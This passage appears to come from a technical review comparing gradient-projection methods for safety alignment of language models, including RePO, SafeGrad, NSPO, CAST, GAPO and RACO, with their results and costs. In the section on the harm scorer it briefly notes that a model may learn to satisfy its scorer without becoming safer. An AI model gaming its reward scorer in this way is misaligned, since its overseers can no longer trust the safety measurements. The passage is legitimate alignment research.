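1. Generate an answer to every prompt in the batch and score its reward and cost.
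2. For safe answers, use the reward gradient alone.
3. For unsafe answers, give the reward gradient a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost-reducing gradient a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
4. Raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch average of $\max(C,0)$, up to a cap.

The weight $\lambda$ never decreases. As it grows, the update for unsafe answers approaches a pure cost step, so RePO comes close to applying CRPO's switch to each answer instead of to the whole policy. RePO does not project the gradients or compare their directions.

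On the Alpaca-7B model, Peng and colleagues' RePO raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 96%, compared with 91% for Safe RLHF. Helpfulness rose by 1.01 points with RePO and fell by 0.71 with Safe RLHF. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, 91% of answers were safe with RePO and 77% with Safe RLHF. Changing what counts as cost can therefore improve both objectives without projection. A projection method could also use the gradient of $\max(C,0)$ as its cost gradient. Projection might suit this cost better than an ordinary one, because the target for this cost is zero.

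### SafeGrad and the protection of safety

Projection has to start from a decision about which gradient gives way. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, give priority to safety. They study services that let customers train a model further on their own data, where a few harmful examples can undo the model's refusals. When the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient and then adds the safety gradient at full strength:

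$$v=g_r^++\rho\,g_c,\qquad\rho=1\text{ by default}.$$

The safety gradient comes from a small trusted set of harmful prompts, 100 by default. SafeGrad minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions on those prompts and the current model's, instead of training on fixed refusals.

Yi and colleagues also measured the conflict as the cosine between the two gradients. It was 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, and −0.16 when all were. In a training run with a quarter harmful data, the cosine stayed negative throughout, so the conflict is unlikely to be due to chance.

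Across datasets with 5% to 25% harmful examples, models trained the ordinary way gave unsafe answers to 49% of harmful prompts. SafeGrad reduced this to 4%, and the next-best defence reduced it to 12%. Accuracy on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with no defence.

Projection has a surprisingly large effect given how small the cosines are. At −0.05, it shortens the customer's gradient by only about 0.1%, and a plain sum would harm safety only if the customer's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. The KL loss makes such a large difference in length plausible. At the start of training the current and original models are identical, so the safety gradient is exactly zero, and it stays short while the model remains close to the original on those prompts. Projection depends only on the safety gradient's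 direction, so it can protect safety even when that gradient is very short. A large enough weight on the KL loss might do the same, but the experiments don't include the KL loss without projection.

Some of SafeGrad's improvement comes from the KL loss. With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad produced 11.7% unsafe answers when it used ordinary refusal examples and 4.4% with the KL loss. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data, produced 32.7%. But SafeInstr's 100 safety examples together get about a tenth of the weight of the customer's 1,000 examples, whereas SafeGrad weights the two losses equally. The difference between 32.7% and 11.7% could therefore come from the weighting, projection, or both.

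*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that, in a similar setting, the safety and helpfulness gradients conflict in a large fraction of updates. It projects one of the two gradients, chosen at random, so on average the update is halfway between the plain sum and PCGrad's projected sum.

### NSPO and the protection of general ability

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect general ability instead. Their method, NSPO, searches for ways to change each layer's weights without changing what the layer does on ordinary text, and it doesn't compute a gradient for general ability.

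Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. A matrix $W$ multiplies a vector of internal activations and passes the result on. NSPO works as follows:

1. Run the starting model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. For each matrix, store the activation vectors that it receives as the columns of a matrix $K$.
2. Compute $KK^\top$ and find its eigenvectors. A large eigenvalue marks a direction that ordinary text uses heavily.
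3. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.0005. Put the rest in a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$.
4. Train on harmful prompts with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, supplies the scores.
5. Multiply each matrix's gradient $G$ by $P$ and update along $GP$.

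Suppose a layer receives two inputs and ordinary text uses only the first, so every column of $K$ is a multiple of $(1,0)$. The projection keeps only the second coordinate, so a row $(3,2)$ of the safety gradient becomes $(0,2)$. The resulting weight update doesn't change the layer's output on ordinary text, but it does change the output on a harmful prompt whose activation vector is $(1,1)$.

If the discarded directions cover everything in $K$, then $PK=0$ and

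$$(W+\eta\,GP)K=WK.$$

Each layer therefore gives the same output as before on the recorded activations. If this holds for every layer that training changes, the network's output on those examples stays the same, because each layer passes unchanged values to the next. The result holds for a step of any size, whereas PCGrad's guarantee requires a small step. Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough step along the projected gradient doesn't worsen the safety objective.

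Both guarantees have limits. The first covers the 1,000 recorded examples, and it protects a new mathematics problem only as far as that problem's activations lie in the same directions. There are also far more recorded tokens than dimensions, so few directions are completely unused, and the threshold sets how much interference to accept. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 examples to 2,000, general ability improved and safety got worse, because fewer directions remained free. Adam could also break the first guarantee, as it can PCGrad's, so an implementer should project the optimiser's final step as well. The second guarantee can hold without any progress, since $GP$ can be zero.

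Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using seven safety and seven general-ability benchmarks. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer and then the average ability score, both calculated from the individual results. DPO-Mix trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, half chosen for helpfulness and half for safety. BFPO and W-DOOR are earlier methods that balance safety and ability within one objective.

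| Method | Llama: harmful / ability | Qwen: harmful / ability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7% / 43.6 | 10.7% / 58.9 |
| DPO-Mix | 8.8% / 39.4 | 11.9% / 58.9 |
| BFPO | 6.7% / 44.2 | 8.0% / 59.1 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3% / 40.8 | 3.8% / 42.5 |
| NSPO | 3.1% / 43.0 | 3.2% / 59.1 |

NSPO had the lowest average rate of harmful answers on both models and kept nearly all of their general ability, while using 40% of the safety data that the other methods used. Its largest loss was 2.9 points on Llama's instruction-following score. On SORRY-Bench, the hardest of the safety benchmarks, both models still gave harmful answers to 17% to 20% of prompts, and some other methods did better.

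An ablation isolates the effect of the projection more clearly. GRPO with no constraint made the models safe but much less capable. With the usual KL penalty, they stayed capable but were less safe. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with the projection, did well on both. The ablation used only one penalty weight, $\beta=0.1$, so a smaller weight might have come close to NSPO.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use gradients instead of activations. Their method, OGPSA, periodically computes one gradient for each of several small ability datasets and removes the component of the safety gradient that lies in their span. The projection protects those abilities only to first order. It also removes components that would have improved them, because OGPSA projects whether or not the gradients conflict. In experiments that trained first on example answers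 and then on preference pairs, OGPSA increased the average gain across their benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied *SAVeR²*, which projects only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, to reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient, then adds the reasoning gradient. This protects reasoning to first order, but the reasoning gradient can still reduce safety. When the conflict is severe, little of the safety gradient remains, so SAVeR² keeps only the reasoning examples that conflict with it least. The first-order guarantee therefore no longer covers the examples that most need protection, those that safety training would harm.

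### Conflict in individual attention heads

All these methods assume that the conflict is worth resolving across the whole network. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured it separately for each attention head, a small component that determines which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. For a head $h$, their conflict score is

$$C(h)=\underbrace{\frac{1-\cos(g_r^h,g_c^h)}{2}}_{\text{gradient conflict}}\times\underbrace{\exp\left(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h)-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\right)}_{\text{sensitivity}}.$$

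The first factor ranges from 0 for aligned gradients to 1 for opposite ones. For the second, Cai and colleagues switched the head off and measured the changes in general accuracy and in refusals of harmful prompts. $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$ are the head's percentile ranks on those two changes, so a head that matters for general accuracy but not for refusals gets a high score.

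High scores were concentrated in a few heads per layer, mostly in layers 10 to 25. Cai and colleagues then trained three models for safety while updating only a quarter of the heads, a method they call CAST. The table gives average general ability and average safety, with higher numbers better for both:

| Heads updated | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
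| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

Updating the lowest-conflict heads preserved more ability than updating the highest-conflict ones on all three models, though the resulting Mistral model was also less safe. Most of the improvement over full training came simply from updating fewer heads. On Llama, updating a random quarter of the heads recovered 21 points of ability, and choosing the quarter by conflict score added 3.5 more.

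On Llama, PCGrad recovered 23 points of ability at almost the same safety, but some of the benefit may come from extra data. Its ability gradient came from general-knowledge questions that ordinary training never used, and on Mistral the score on that kind of question rose from 47% to 53%, above the starting model's score. A plain sum of the gradients could also have used this data.

The measurements help to answer whether one cosine for the whole network is informative. That cosine is a weighted sum over parts of the network,

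$$\cos(g_r,g_c)=\sum_h\frac{\lVert g_r^h\rVert\lVert g_c^h\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert\lVert g_c\rVert}\cos(g_r^h,g_c^h),$$

so agreement in some heads can cancel opposition in others. Converting Cai and colleagues' gradient scores back to cosines shows this happening. On Llama, the most opposed quarter of heads had an average cosine of −0.26 and the least opposed quarter +0.34, while the average over all heads was about +0.04. The averages for Qwen and Mistral were also close to zero. (Sorting noisy readings would create some of this spread by itself.)

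A single cosine shows whether a small plain step along one gradient harms the other objective, but it doesn't show where the conflict is or predict how much ability the model will lose over a whole training run. Even the per-head gradient score was an unreliable predictor. Its correlation with the loss of general knowledge per unit of safety gained was −0.13 on Llama, 0.52 on Qwen and 0.67 on Mistral, compared with at least 0.94 for the combined score. But each correlation is based on only four groups of heads, so even 0.94 could be due to chance.

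Where the conflict occurs also depends on the ability being tested. When Cai and colleagues measured conflict with grade-school mathematics problems instead of general-knowledge questions, the lowest-conflict quarter was no longer the best one to update. They suggest that switching off one head at a time underestimates the contribution of heads that work together in multi-step reasoning.

### GAPO's rescaled gradients

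GAPO, Li and colleagues' method, gives neither objective priority. It divides each gradient by a power of its length, $\lVert g\rVert^p$, and then applies MGDA. The first-order gain in each objective is therefore proportional to $\lVert g\rVert^p$, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster.

With two conflicting gradients, this produces three rules from earlier sections. Setting $p=0$ gives MGDA, $p=1$ gives the direction that CCPO uses, and $p=2$ gives PCGrad's. In the running example, $p=2$ gives $(0.1,0.2)$, which is parallel to PCGrad's average of $(0.5,1)$. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore close to a direct comparison of the three:

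| Rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Both GAPO versions beat MGDA on both objectives. When GPT-4o, rather than the scoring models used in training, judged the answers, the $p=1$ version did clearly better than the $p=2$ version.

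A variant, P-GAPO, lets the user choose the balance between the two objectives by scaling each gradient to length 1 and taking a weighted sum. It no longer guarantees that both objectives improve. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the objective with the smaller weight gets worse if the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25.

### Compute, memory and the harm scorer

Storing one gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, and a projection method has to store at least one more. SafeGrad reduces this requirement by training only a small set of added parameters. With the refusal loss, its GPU memory use over time was still twice that of ordinary training, and with the KL loss, which also needs a copy of the original model, it was 3.8 times as high.

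GAPO saves memory by calculating its weights from only the last layer's gradients. Cai and colleagues found less conflict in the final layers than in the middle ones, so those weights may not reflect the conflict elsewhere in the network. CAST's diagnosis takes about a minute per head with 100 examples, or roughly 17 hours on one GPU for Llama's 1,024 heads.

NSPO takes less compute because it needs no second backward pass. Compared with GRPO without a KL penalty, the projection added 5% to 8% to the time per update and used about 3 GB more memory. NSPO was about 20% faster than GRPO with the penalty.

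The harm scorer may be a bigger weakness than the extra computation, because projection can protect only the kind of safety that the scorer or the safety examples capture. RePO's cost model rated 96% of the trained Alpaca model's answers as safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% as safe. GPT-4 judged answers to different prompts, which were probably harder, since it also rated fewer of the starting model's answers as safe (24%, compared with the cost model's 44%). Still, evaluating a model with the scorer used to train it can miss cases where the model has learned to satisfy the scorer without becoming safer. NSPO's tests are more convincing on this point because GPT-4 and separate classifiers judged the answers.

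### Comparisons with a weighted sum

As in robot control, the important question is whether these methods beat a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. Only two of the experiments vary the weights of the competing sum:

| Method | Closest comparison with a weighted sum |
|---|---|
| NSPO | One 50/50 mix of preferences and one KL weight |
| SafeGrad | Safety examples mixed in at one proportion |
| PCGrad in CAST's experiments | None with the same ability data |
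| RePO | A learned multiplier |
| P-GAPO | Weighted sums at four settings |
| RACO | Weighted sums at five settings |

P-GAPO generally did better than the weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods achieved much better trade-offs than averaging the parameters of two separately trained models.

RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, has stronger results. It uses CAGrad but caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user chose, because ordinary CAGrad often moved too far towards the less important objective. On two Qwen 3 models and two Gemma 3 models, RACO achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than weighted sums did at the same five settings. GPT-5.1, judging mainly on harmlessness, preferred RACO's answers in every comparison when the weight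 on helpfulness was 0.8, but not always when that weight was lower. RACO also had a tuning advantage, because its correction strength was 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the model, and the weighted sum had no equivalent setting.
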